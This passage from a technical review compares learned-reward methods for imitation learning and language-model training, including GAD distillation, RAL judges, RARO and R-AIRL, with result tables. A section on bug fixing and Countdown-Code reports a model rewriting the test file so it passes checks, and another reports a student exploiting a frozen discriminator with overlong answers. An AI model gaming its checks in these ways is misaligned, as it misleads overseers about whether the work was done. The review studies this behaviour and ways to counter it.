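| New policy, BC-IRL reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| New policy, AIRL reward | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Original GAIL policy | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Cloned policy | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

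Only about 5% of the largest cube lies inside the original one, so nearly all of its goals were new. The first two rows compare the rewards fairly, and BC-IRL clearly leads at 55 cm. The methods in the bottom two rows could not be trained on the new goals, so their results show the value of having a reward to train with. With five demonstrations instead of 100, BC-IRL still succeeded 69% of the time in the largest cube, against 42% for AIRL.

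Differentiating through the policy update rules out RL algorithms in which the reward affects the policy only through a critic, including most methods that reuse old data. Training also depended on the learning rates. Success on the original goals was 100% with a policy learning rate of 0.001 and the right reward learning rate, but never above 59% with a policy learning rate of 0.01.

### Weak clones and unfamiliar states

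A reward taken from a clone can't be much better than the clone, but its usefulness seems to depend on how the clone fails. Watson and colleagues found that CSIL could solve complex control tasks from a single demonstration, even where the clone itself was ineffective. On a nut-assembly task with camera images, both the clone and CSIL failed despite plenty of demonstrations. The single-demonstration clone probably produced the right actions along the expert's path and failed only when it drifted away, so a reward for returning to the path was enough. The nut-assembly clone seems to have produced wrong actions even in familiar situations, and its reward repeated the error.

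Scherer and colleagues had a similar result. CSIL++ made no real progress on their own nut-assembly task, the only task where ten times as many demonstrations helped more than practice. They also warn that the reward reinforces an expert's faults, such as hesitation. Zhang and colleagues expect problems when the base model is small, the SFT data are poor or the model has overfitted. None of this shows that a discriminator would have worked better, and DAC did worse than CSIL on the harder manipulation tasks.

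In principle, a discriminator has an advantage in unfamiliar states. In the earlier two-step task, every demonstration started at X rather than Y, so CSIL's reward at Y is zero for both actions. If the expert has another decision to make in the good state, the clone's confidence there still draws the learner to that state. If the run ends on arrival, there are no further log-probabilities to guide the learner, but a discriminator that scores states can reward the arrival itself.

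Language models also lack CSIL's fallback to a neutral reward on unfamiliar inputs. Nothing makes an SFT model and its base model agree on unfamiliar text, so their log-ratio there can be spuriously high, and freezing the reward leaves the error uncorrected. Wulfmeier and colleagues needed some of the model's own text to get rewards that tracked quality on every task, and CSIL's optional refinement uses the learner's data for much the same purpose. Xu and colleagues' co-pretraining goes further, using the clone's log-probabilities only as a starting point and correcting them through adversarial training.

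## Supervised warm-up before adversarial training in language-model distillation

Adversarial training can also start from a fine-tuned language model, although starting from a cloned policy mostly failed in simulated control. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this order for *distillation*, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The Microsoft Research group assumed a commercial teacher whose API returns text but no token probabilities, a limit developers usually handle with SFT on the teacher's answers. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), runs SFT for one pass through the data (an *epoch*), then switches to a discriminator's score as the reward. The student never trains on both losses at once, so the developer chooses when to switch rather than how to weight the losses.

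### Scoring answers in pairs

GAD's discriminator reads a prompt $x$ and an answer, and gives the whole answer a single score $D$. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, $y_T$ from the teacher and $y_S$ from the student:

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(D(x,y_T) - D(x,y_S)\big)\big],\qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss is 0.31 if the teacher's answer scores 1 point higher and 0.05 if it scores 3 points higher. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding the same number to both scores doesn't change it.

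The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer. Training then goes as follows:

1. For one epoch, fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers, and train the discriminator with the pairwise loss. This is the warm-up.
2. Sample eight answers to each prompt from the student and score them with the discriminator.
3. Subtract the average of the eight scores from each one and divide by their standard deviation. Use the result as the advantage in a policy update, with a weak penalty for moving away from a reference model.
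4. Update the discriminator on the student's new answers, each paired with the teacher's.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for two more epochs.

The RL algorithm in step 3 is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares each answer with the student's other answers to the same prompt, so it needs no critic.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that a perfect discriminator's score is $\log\big(\tau(y\mid x)/q(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $\tau$ is the teacher's probability for the answer and $q$ is the student's. GRPO subtracts the constant, which leaves AIRL's reward applied to whole answers. In theory, GAD should therefore be mode-seeking, like AIRL.

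A toy experiment by Chi and colleagues is consistent with this. The teacher's distribution over the numbers 0 to 9 has several peaks, and the student can represent only one bell curve. SFT spread the student over all the peaks, while GAD concentrated it in a region it could match. Chi and colleagues believe this also makes GAD better for real language models, but the experiment can't show that, because its student was designed to be unable to represent the teacher's distribution, whereas a model with billions of parameters can produce many styles of answer.

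### Scores from an AI grader

For the main experiments, Chi and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a record of real chatbot conversations. The students were five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models already trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt, then graded both the reference and the student's answer from 1 to 10. The score is the student's grade as a percentage of the two grades' sum, so 50 means the two grades were equal. "Other" is the average score on three sets of prompts from outside LMSYS-Chat.

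| Student | LMSYS: original | SFT | GAD | Other: original | SFT | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

GAD beat SFT for every student. The margin was larger on the unfamiliar prompts, where SFT alone barely improved the Qwen models. Human judges also preferred GAD's answers to SFT's in most of the comparisons.

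However, the differences are small. If GPT-4o gives the reference an 8, the 7B student's 1.6-point lead on LMSYS corresponds to about half a grade. GPT-4o was also instructed to reward detail, and GAD's answers were longer. The 7B student averaged 414 tokens on LMSYS after GAD and 320 after SFT, compared with 329 for the teacher. The 14B student outscored GPT-5-Chat (52.1 against 51.7), which is odd for a model trained only to imitate it. This suggests that the scores depend on something besides similarity to the teacher.

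Chi and colleagues also saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length. Picking the best of many noisy scores raises the reported score for any method, but most for methods whose scores fluctuate a lot during training.

Two later groups repeated the comparison. Ma and colleagues used three other AI graders and found that, on LMSYS, GAD led SFT by 0.2, 0.1 and 1.8 points with the 7B Qwen student. With the 8B Llama student, it led by 1.3, 1.7 and 2.5 points, more than in the original experiment. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, found GAD ahead in 14 of 16 comparisons, usually by less than a point. With a 1B Llama student, GAD scored 42.57 on LMSYS, below SFT's 43.04. GAD therefore seems to improve on SFT in judged chat, but the size of the gain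 depends on the student and the grader.

The gain may also be specific to chat. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GAD to train Qwen3-4B for competition maths, where answers are right or wrong. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 24.2% to 27.5%. It rose to 65.0% when the rewards came instead from a checklist that the teacher wrote by comparing its own answers with the student's, though that method queries the teacher throughout training.

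### Removing one warm-up at a time

To see what the warm-up contributes, Chi and colleagues retrained the 7B Qwen student with parts of it missing:

| Training | LMSYS | Other |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| No student warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| No discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Full GAD scores 1.6 points higher than SFT on LMSYS, which is the gain from replacing the last two epochs of SFT with adversarial training. Comparing full GAD with the last row isolates the effect of the discriminator's warm-up, because the student had its epoch of SFT in both runs. The warm-up adds 1.8 points on LMSYS and 2.3 elsewhere, so without it the adversarial stage gave no improvement over SFT alone.

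The run without student warm-up may not isolate SFT's contribution to the hybrid, because Chi and colleagues write that the original Qwen model initialised both the student and the discriminator for its adversarial stage. If only the student lacked a warm-up, SFT contributed 1.1 points on LMSYS and only 0.3 on the other prompts. If neither model had one, this run is the baseline for the other two, and warming up the student alone lowered the score from 49.7 to 49.0 on LMSYS and from 49.7 to 47.7 elsewhere. A run that warmed up only the discriminator would isolate SFT's contribution.

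Some of these gaps are too small to interpret. Suppose the student's grades vary by 1.5 points from answer to answer and the reference always gets an 8. Over 500 prompts, the difference between two models' scores then has a standard error of about 0.3, before counting any variation between training runs. The gap of 0.2 between SFT and the run without discriminator warm-up is smaller than this error, while the gaps above 1 probably reflect real differences between the trained models. But each row gives a single score, so another training run could change even those larger gaps.

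Two other ablations show that GAD is sensitive to its discriminator. With the 3B student, replacing the pairwise loss with an ordinary classification loss lowered the LMSYS score from 48.9 to 47.9, and using a 7B discriminator instead of the 3B one lowered it to 47.8.

### Exploiting a frozen discriminator

Chi and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator has to keep learning. They fine-tuned a student for one epoch, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its answers for two epochs. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student's answers began to grow far beyond the teacher's usual length, up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning.

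The frozen discriminator had learned to separate the teacher's answers from those of one student. It had presumably been trained on few answers of 1,300 tokens, so it could easily score them too highly, and once it was frozen, further training could not correct the error. The student in this run had been through SFT, so a supervised start doesn't protect against a fixed reward that is wrong.

This also bears on whether GAD learns a reusable reward. The frozen discriminator failed as a reward even for the student it was trained on, which is an easier test than training a new policy from scratch. But that discriminator was never part of an adversarial game. Chi and colleagues did not freeze the final discriminator from a full GAD run and train a fresh student on it, so the retraining test has yet to be done for GAD.

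### Keeping old answers as negatives

GAD keeps training its discriminator, but only on the student's latest answers. When the student stops making a particular mistake, the discriminator gets no more examples of it and can forget how to recognise it. Ma and colleagues, at Meta AI, keep a pool of the last 4,096 pairs and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still trains only on its new answers, and the discriminator trains on no more examples than in GAD.

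Suppose the teacher's answers are clear 90% of the time, vague 9% and rambling 1%. The student's answers are now 50% clear, 49% vague and 1% rambling, but over recent steps they were 30%, 30% and 40%. The perfect discriminator's scores are:

| Kind of answer | New answers only | Half from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Vague | −1.69 | −1.48 |
| Rambling | 0 | −3.02 |

With only new answers, rambling gets a score of zero because the student now rambles exactly as often as the teacher. That is above the student's average score of −0.54, so GRPO reinforces rambling again. With the pool, rambling gets the lowest score.

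Ma and colleagues trained GAD and their own version with three paired random seeds for each of two students. The pool added an average of 1.0 to 2.0 points across four sets of prompts, depending on the student and the grader, and it raised the score in all 24 combinations of student, grader and prompt set. For the Qwen student, it added at least as much as GAD had added to SFT. In the one run they examined closely, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below 50% once during training, compared with six times for GAD.

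The pool holds only about 16 steps' worth of pairs, out of several hundred steps of adversarial training, so it can smooth out sudden changes in the student but can't preserve mistakes from much earlier. Its small size is also an advantage because, once the student stops changing, the pool contains the same kinds of answers as the latest batch and no longer distorts the reward.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues point to another weakness in GAD's discriminator. GRPO learns from differences between the student's own answers, but the pairwise loss only trains the discriminator to score the teacher's answer above each of them. If the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers both score 0, the average loss is 0.13. If the student answers score 1 and −1 instead, the loss rises to 0.18, although only then can GRPO learn which answer is better. In a GAD run with the 3B Qwen student, about 8.5% of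 the groups of eight had almost no spread in their scores. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so noise in these groups becomes large advantages. Cui, Zhu and colleagues added a loss that spreads the discriminator's scores and a formula that exaggerates clear differences. These changes raised the student's LMSYS score from 48.44 to 50.19, a gain of 1.75 points, which was again larger than GAD's gain over SFT (1.38 points, from 47.06).

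A faster option is to drop the discriminator. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples the original student's answers once, warms up the student with SFT, then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO is a supervised loss that here raises the probability of the teacher's answer relative to the original student's. Across four students and four sets of prompts, SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 cases, and training the 7B student took about 4 hours instead of 40. The comparison used GAD's published scores, so the two methods were not trained in the same set-up or graded in the same session.

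Replacing SODA's old answers with new ones during training lowered the 3B Qwen student's score from 49.2 to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on the timing. This need not contradict the lesson of the frozen discriminator, because DPO uses a fixed list of answers and doesn't involve searching for ones that a reward overrates. DPO also treats every student answer on the list as bad, and Chen and colleagues argue that this becomes less accurate as the student improves.

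### A robot policy without discriminator warm-up

*TAD* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) applied a similar method to a robot policy and left out the discriminator's warm-up. The student is a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated arm. It had been through SFT, but on demonstrations from a different source, and it put an object on a plate in 26.2% of trials. The discriminator is a small network that takes only the arm's eight joint positions as input. It compares the student's positions with a fixed set of 12,800 recorded from a teacher that succeeds 93.8% of the time.

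The first versions didn't work:

| Version | Discriminator accuracy | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Positions and actions, heavily trained discriminator | up to 0.998 | 25.4% |
| The same, lightly trained discriminator | 0.7–0.8 | about 26% |
| Positions only, policy learning rate 0.000002 | about 0.78 | 26.2% |
| Positions only, policy learning rate 0.00005 | – | 68.8% |
| The same, then four updates per batch | – | 76.6% |

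The learning rate seems to have been the main obstacle. Even a method that uses the teacher's own action probabilities reached only 28.1% at the lowest rate, but it reached 81.6% at the highest. This method needed a fifth as many practice runs as the best version of TAD.

This shows that adversarial training can succeed without a discriminator warm-up. Zhu and Wang never tried a warm-up, so their result doesn't show whether one would have helped. Their discriminator also had much less to learn than GAD's. In the first version, it separated the two robots almost perfectly within a few steps, whereas a language-model discriminator has to judge whole answers on any subject.

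The results come from a single task, with no repeated training runs. Zhu and Wang also did not run SFT on the same teacher's recordings for comparison. The gain of 50 percentage points is over a student that had never learned from this teacher, so SFT alone might have achieved much of it.

### Why warm-up did better than in simulated control

The language-model result may agree with the control experiments more than it first appears to. In both the language-model test and Xu and colleagues' control tasks, warming up the policy helped little unless the reward was warmed up too. This supports the idea that the reward has to match the policy at the start, although the language-model test had one run per configuration. Jena and colleagues' control policies collapsed even though the discriminator had been trained first, which this idea can't explain.

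An untrained critic may have caused that collapse, and GRPO has no critic. Neither Chi and colleagues nor Zhu and Wang compared GRPO with an algorithm that uses one, so this explanation is untested.

The students also start with different levels of skill. A control policy starts from random weights and gets all its skill from cloning, so it has none left if adversarial training erases what it cloned. The 7B Qwen model scored 48.7 before it was trained on any of GPT-5-Chat's answers. If it lost everything it learned in the warm-up, it would still be a competent chatbot, and the failure would look like a lack of progress rather than a collapse. The ablation is consistent with this but doesn't test it.

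Chi and colleagues think the student's warm-up helps because the discriminator could otherwise tell student from teacher too easily. They did not test this explanation separately, and other results make it doubtful. In Ma and colleagues' run, GAD improved on SFT even though the discriminator picked out the teacher's answer 89% of the time on average. Zhu and Wang's robot did no better when they weakened its discriminator. GRPO compares the student's answers only with one another, so a large gap between student and teacher needn't weaken its signal.

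A warm-up may also help by removing bad answers that a faulty reward would reinforce. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, tested this on maths problems, using the teacher's token probabilities as the reward instead of a discriminator. After training, their student, a 1.7B Qwen3 model without instruction training, hit the length limit on 99.4% of its answers to AIME problems, and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher almost never wrote such answers. But even before the student's training began, the teacher gave its highest rewards to the student's few long, repetitive answers, and RL made them common.

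Starting from an SFT version of the student avoided the collapse and raised the final average accuracy from 10.2% to 16.4%. Some of that gain may have come from the SFT student being stronger to begin with. Cui, Yan and colleagues also tried keeping the original student and ignoring every answer that reached the length limit. This also avoided the collapse and raised accuracy to 13.2%, about half the gain from SFT.

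## Learned rewards for reasoning models, with and without direct supervision

Most of the evidence for GAD came from chat, where success means a higher grade from another model. Multiplication and coding answers can be checked for correctness, so a researcher can withhold the check during training and use it afterwards to measure how much of that signal a learned reward recovered. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, using a method they call reinforced adversarial learning (RAL). A discriminator, which they call a judge, learns to tell reference answers from generated ones and supplies the only task reward. They compared RAL with the usual way of training reasoning models, which is RL with rewards from a *checker*, a program that marks each answer right or wrong.

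### A judge that receives only the answer

RAL trains two language models from the Qwen3 family, a generator and a judge:

1. The generator makes several attempts at each problem, usually eight. Each attempt consists of some reasoning and a final answer.
2. The judge receives the problem and the final answer, but not the reasoning. It outputs one token, A for "reference" or B for "generated", and the probability of A is the reward. Badly formatted attempts get zero.
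3. GRPO updates the generator on these rewards, with a weak penalty for moving away from the original model.
4. The judge trains on the new answers and the matching references with an ordinary classification loss.

A rule can pause step 4 when the judge grows too strong. The program keeps a running average of the judge's accuracy on new batches, measured before each update. If the average passes 0.90 on multiplication or 0.75 on the other tasks, the program skips the judge's update so the generator can catch up. After 20 or 50 skips in a row, the judge updates anyway. Without such a rule, the judge could score every generated answer close to zero, which would leave GRPO with mostly noise to learn from. Bou and colleagues did not test how much the pause contributes.

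When a problem has only one right answer, a perfect judge is equivalent to a checker. If the generator finds the right answer with probability $q$, the judge gives that answer a score of $1/(1+q)$, which is 0.95 when $q$ is 5% and 0.51 when $q$ is 95%, and gives every wrong answer zero. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so training depends only on which answers are right, not on the size of the score.

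Real judges are imperfect, which can be an advantage. For example, 4,837 × 2,916 is 14,104,692. An answer ending in 5 must be wrong, because 7 × 6 ends in 2, and an answer near 24 million is far too large. A judge that has learned only such rough tests can rank wrong answers by how wrong they are. Bou and colleagues found that the generator's errors became smaller as its accuracy rose, and that larger judges' scores tracked the size of the error more closely.

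### SFT, judges and checkers on three tasks

The first task is to multiply two four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, the model gets three or four numbers and a target, and must write a Python expression that reaches the target using each number once. In the third, the model converts SMILES, a text notation for molecules, into a chemical formula. For example, CCO is ethanol, so the answer is C2H6O.

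The table gives the share of 800 test problems solved, with the generator's size in brackets:

| Training | Multiplication (0.6B) | Countdown-Code (1.7B) | Chemical formulas (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the reference answers | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Checker alone | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Judge × checker, judge the size of the generator | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| Judge alone, the size of the generator | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
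| Judge alone, best size | 0.949 (4B) | 0.878 (32B) | 0.816 (32B) |

With a large enough judge, RAL matches the checker on the first two tasks and beats it on the third. Each figure comes from the checkpoint with the highest true accuracy, which a developer without a checker could not identify.

The models in the SFT row differ from the others in their use of reasoning as well as their loss. Because the references contain only final answers, Bou and colleagues trained and tested the SFT models with reasoning switched off, while every other model could reason for thousands of tokens before answering. The gap between 0.005 and 0.949 on multiplication therefore mostly shows how much reasoning helps a small model. An SFT model has to work out every digit of the product without writing down any intermediate steps. The thousands digit alone depends on four products of digits and a carry from the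 columns below. Memorising doesn't help either, because there are 81 million possible problems and only 20,000 examples.

Countdown-Code requires search, so a model that can't reason before answering has to commit to the start of an expression without trying any combinations. A problem may also have several right answers, and SFT penalises all of them except the one in the reference.

A similar experiment supports this explanation. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained a 1.5B model adversarially on a version of Countdown in which the target is always 24. SFT scored 40.7% however many tokens the model was allowed. The adversarially trained model did worse than SFT with 256 tokens (33.1%), which left little room to reason, but it scored 40.9% with 512 tokens and 61.3% with 4,096.

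Working out a chemical formula takes less reasoning than the other tasks. Each symbol in a SMILES string adds an atom, and the number of hydrogens attached to it depends mainly on its neighbours. The answer is therefore a sum of local contributions, which a network can learn to compute directly from 18,000 examples. Counting atoms one by one in writing gives the model many chances to make an error, and a single error makes the answer wrong. The generator is also much larger than on the other tasks, which may have helped SFT. RL with the checker alone reached only 0.679, so learning the reward can't be what limited RL here.

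Policy supervision helped more on this task than any reward did, but none of the methods in the table combines the two. An obvious experiment would be to start the formula generator from the SFT model and then add the judge.

### The effect of judge size

On Countdown-Code, generators trained with small judges stopped improving or got worse. The 14B judge came close to the checker, and the 32B judge overtook it after about 4,000 training steps. On multiplication, the 1.7B and 4B judges nearly matched the checker by 2,000 steps.

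Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the baselines, which also contributed to its best results. RAL's lead over the checker is within the margin of error on multiplication (0.949 ± 0.016 against 0.938 ± 0.017) and on Countdown-Code (0.878 ± 0.023 against 0.858 ± 0.024).

Larger discriminators don't always help. In the GAD experiments, a 3B student scored slightly lower when trained with a 7B discriminator than with a 3B one. Unlike bare numbers, which contain almost no stylistic clues, chat answers contain many that have nothing to do with quality, and a stronger discriminator may simply find more of them.

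"Reference answers alone" slightly understates the supervision on two of the tasks, because the judges' prompts also contain hints. The Countdown-Code prompt lists the rules for a valid solution, and the multiplication prompt describes the references as exact products. A judge that can already do some arithmetic can use these hints, and a larger one can presumably use them better.

### Multiplying the judge by a checker

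Judge × checker is a hybrid with reward supervision. It multiplies the judge's score by the correctness label, so a wrong answer gets zero reward even if it looks convincing. Hybrid-AIRL instead added supervision as an extra loss.

The hybrid's judge was only as large as the generator, so comparing the hybrid with the best judge-only results would be unfair. At equal judge size, the hybrid leads the judge alone by 6 points on multiplication and 14 on Countdown-Code, and ties with it on chemical formulas. It ties with the checker alone on the first two tasks and leads it by 10 points on formulas. On each task, the hybrid therefore roughly matches the better of its two parts but doesn't clearly beat it.

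On multiplication, the judge has no influence on the hybrid's training. All right answers to a problem are the same number, so the judge gives them the same score $c$, and the hybrid's reward is $c$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO's rescaling then cancels $c$. If three of eight attempts are right, each of the three gets an advantage of 1.29 whether $c$ is 1 or 0.6.

The same argument nearly holds for chemical formulas, which makes the hybrid's 10-point lead over the checker puzzling. The checker accepts the elements in any order, so the judge could still favour the usual order, but that effect seems too small to explain the lead. Chance differences between training runs are a more likely cause. The reported margins of error, about 3 points, are about what the choice of 800 test problems alone would produce, so they probably don't account for differences between runs. If two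 nearly identical methods can end up 10 points apart, the 32B judge's 14-point lead over the checker is weaker evidence than it looks.

There is still good reason to expect a judge to beat a checker on hard problems. If the generator solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 66% of groups, and GRPO learns nothing from a checker's rewards in those groups. A judge can still score a formula with one hydrogen too many higher than one with the wrong elements. Bou and colleagues saw useful differences in reward in substantially more groups with the judge than with the checker. Multiplying the judge's reward by the checker's removes this advantage, because every wrong answer then gets zero.

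The judge could have influenced the hybrid on Countdown-Code, where a problem can have more than one right answer, but the hybrid still tied with the checker. Bou and colleagues did not combine the checker with their larger judges.

### When the checker misses something

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduced the product for tasks where being correct is not enough, such as fixing bugs in Python programs. A 7B model trained on a checker alone learned to rewrite the whole program, even though it was prompted not to. SFT and training on the discriminator alone both produced small, human-looking edits that often didn't work. The hybrid raised the share of working fixes from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the checker alone, while keeping its edits close to human size. It succeeds more clearly here than in the arithmetic results, because each part fails at something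 the other does well.

Damani and colleagues are only partly right that multiplying puts correctness first and removes the need for a mixing weight. The expected reward is the share of answers that pass times the discriminator's average score for those answers. Suppose rewriting passes 65% of the time with an average score of 0.2, and small edits pass 50% of the time with an average score of 0.5. The expected rewards are 0.13 and 0.25, so training would favour small edits, even though they pass less often. If the reward used the fourth root of the discriminator's score instead, the values would be 0.43 and 0.42, and training would favour rewriting. The exponent on the score therefore acts as a hidden mixing weight, which Damani and colleagues fix at 1.

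In the version of Countdown-Code used in these experiments, the checker runs the test file that the model hands back, so a model can cheat by rewriting the test. A 3B model trained on this checker alone soon did almost nothing but cheat. Training with the hybrid raised true accuracy from about 20% to 60%, and the model cheated about 1% of the time.

Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them worked almost as well on bug fixing but much worse here. Suppose that cheating always passes but gets a discriminator score near 0, while an honest attempt passes 20% of the time and gets a score of 0.5 whether or not it passes. The average sum is then about 1.0 for cheating and 0.7 for an honest attempt, while the average product is about 0 for cheating and 0.1 for an honest attempt. With the sum, honest attempts would get a higher reward than cheating only once they passed more than half the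 time, and the model may have stopped making them by then.

Ten percent of the demonstrations contained cheating. In principle, a perfect discriminator would tolerate some cheating, because it gives a score of ½ to anything the policy does exactly as often as the demonstrations do. The hybrid ended with a cheating rate well below 10%. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then nearly vanished, perhaps because GRPO can't reinforce behaviour the model has stopped producing.

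Damani and colleagues also tried policy supervision. They started RL on the checker from the SFT model and penalised departures from that model. Cheating stayed above 96% at every penalty strength they tried. The strongest penalty was only 0.01, so a much stronger one might have worked. But on a story-writing task, stronger penalties limited the gain in reward even within this range, which is the usual trade-off.

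Damani and colleagues' discriminator-only model barely improved on Countdown-Code, whereas Bou and colleagues' equal-sized judge brought a smaller generator to 0.718. Training length may explain much of this difference. Damani and colleagues made one pass through 15,000 problems in batches of 128, or about 117 updates, while Bou and colleagues trained for thousands of updates. The original models, the demonstrations and the judges' prompts also differed.

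### Comparing answers in pairs

Cai and colleagues also train without a checker, but their discriminator reasons before it decides. A single model serves as both the policy and the discriminator, or critic. The policy answers a question, and the critic receives that answer and the expert's in random order, then either identifies the expert's or declares a tie. On the maths tasks, the critic's reward is 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so declaring a tie gives a higher expected reward when its chance of choosing correctly is below 55%. The policy's reward is 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

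They call the method relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization (RARO), and tested it on Countdown and on DeepMath, a set of harder maths problems:

| Accuracy (%) | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 3B | DeepMath, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 |
| Checker | 57.7 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

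RARO beat SFT in every comparison. It improved on the original model 94% as much as training with the checker did on Countdown, but only 55% to 60% as much on DeepMath. SFT again used answers without reasoning, and it made the 7B model slightly worse on DeepMath.

The rewards may explain why DeepMath was harder. Checking a Countdown expression takes only a little arithmetic, but checking a DeepMath answer may require solving the problem. When the policy's answer is right, it usually matches the expert's, and the critic calls a tie, which gives a reward of 0.6. If the policy's answer is wrong and the critic identifies the expert's answer 80% of the time, the wrong answer gets 0.2 on average. But if the critic can't tell which answer is the expert's and calls a tie, the wrong answer also gets 0.6, and the policy learns nothing from the comparison. In training, the 1.5B critic settled at about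 70% ties, while the finished policy solved only 41% of test problems. Unless the training problems were much easier, many of those ties must have involved wrong answers.

Removing the critic's reasoning lowered accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 35.9%, the same as SFT, because the critic then declared a tie every time. Bou and colleagues' judges worked without reasoning, but their tasks were simpler, they could be much larger than the generator, and they gave a probability instead of a verdict. Their generators were also Qwen3 models, which can already reason, whereas Cai and colleagues deliberately chose Qwen2.5 models that had not been trained to reason. RARO's lower scores relative to the checker therefore don't show that it is the worse method.

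Without old answers to train on, the critic also forgot earlier tricks, and the policy cycled through them until training collapsed. Accuracy in that run was 35.4%. GAD's pool of old answers was meant to prevent the same forgetting.

### Rewards for the reasoning itself

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score the reasoning as well as the answer, so their demonstrations have to include the expert's reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, doesn't simply label expert text as good and generated text as bad, because a discriminator could then succeed by recognising style. It uses these labels instead:

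- **Good:** the expert's reasoning, and any generated reasoning that reaches the expert's final answer.
- **Bad:** generated reasoning that reaches a different answer, and corrupted copies of the expert's reasoning.

For GSM8K (school maths problems), a program makes the corrupted copies by flipping signs or changing numbers. For MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MedReason (medical exam questions), a language model writes plausible arguments for the wrong options.

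With answer matching, R-AIRL is another hybrid with reward supervision, in which the labels train the discriminator. Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as working without a verifier, but comparing a final answer with the expert's is a correctness check whenever the expert is right. In a test on GSM8K with a 3B model, answer matching raised accuracy from 31% to 56%. Adding the corrupted copies raised it by at most 2 more points, though they made the discriminator better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

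The discriminator can score the reasoning at three densities. A *sparse* reward uses only the last token, an *interval* reward uses every fifteenth token, and a *dense* reward uses every token.

| Accuracy (%) | SFT | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
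| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

Fanconi and colleagues report that R-AIRL beats SFT in seven of the nine settings when they pick the best reward density for each setting. That selection makes little difference to the count, because the sparse reward alone also beats SFT in seven settings. The interval reward does so in six and the dense reward in four.

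The gains are large only on GSM8K, where the sparse reward leads SFT by about 14 to 16 points. Elsewhere no gain exceeds 2.5 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 2 points. The clearest difference there is on MMLU-Pro, where Llama scores lower with the sparse reward than with SFT. The SFT scores on GSM8K may be unusually low. The models could already follow instructions before training, and copying short human solutions can make such a model worse, as SFT did to the 7B model on DeepMath. The original models' scores would have shown whether this happened on GSM8K.

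The policy trained with the checker is more accurate than the one trained with a learned reward in all nine settings. A developer who has the experts' final answers can build such a checker from them, so learning a reward gave no advantage in accuracy.

### Why dense rewards failed

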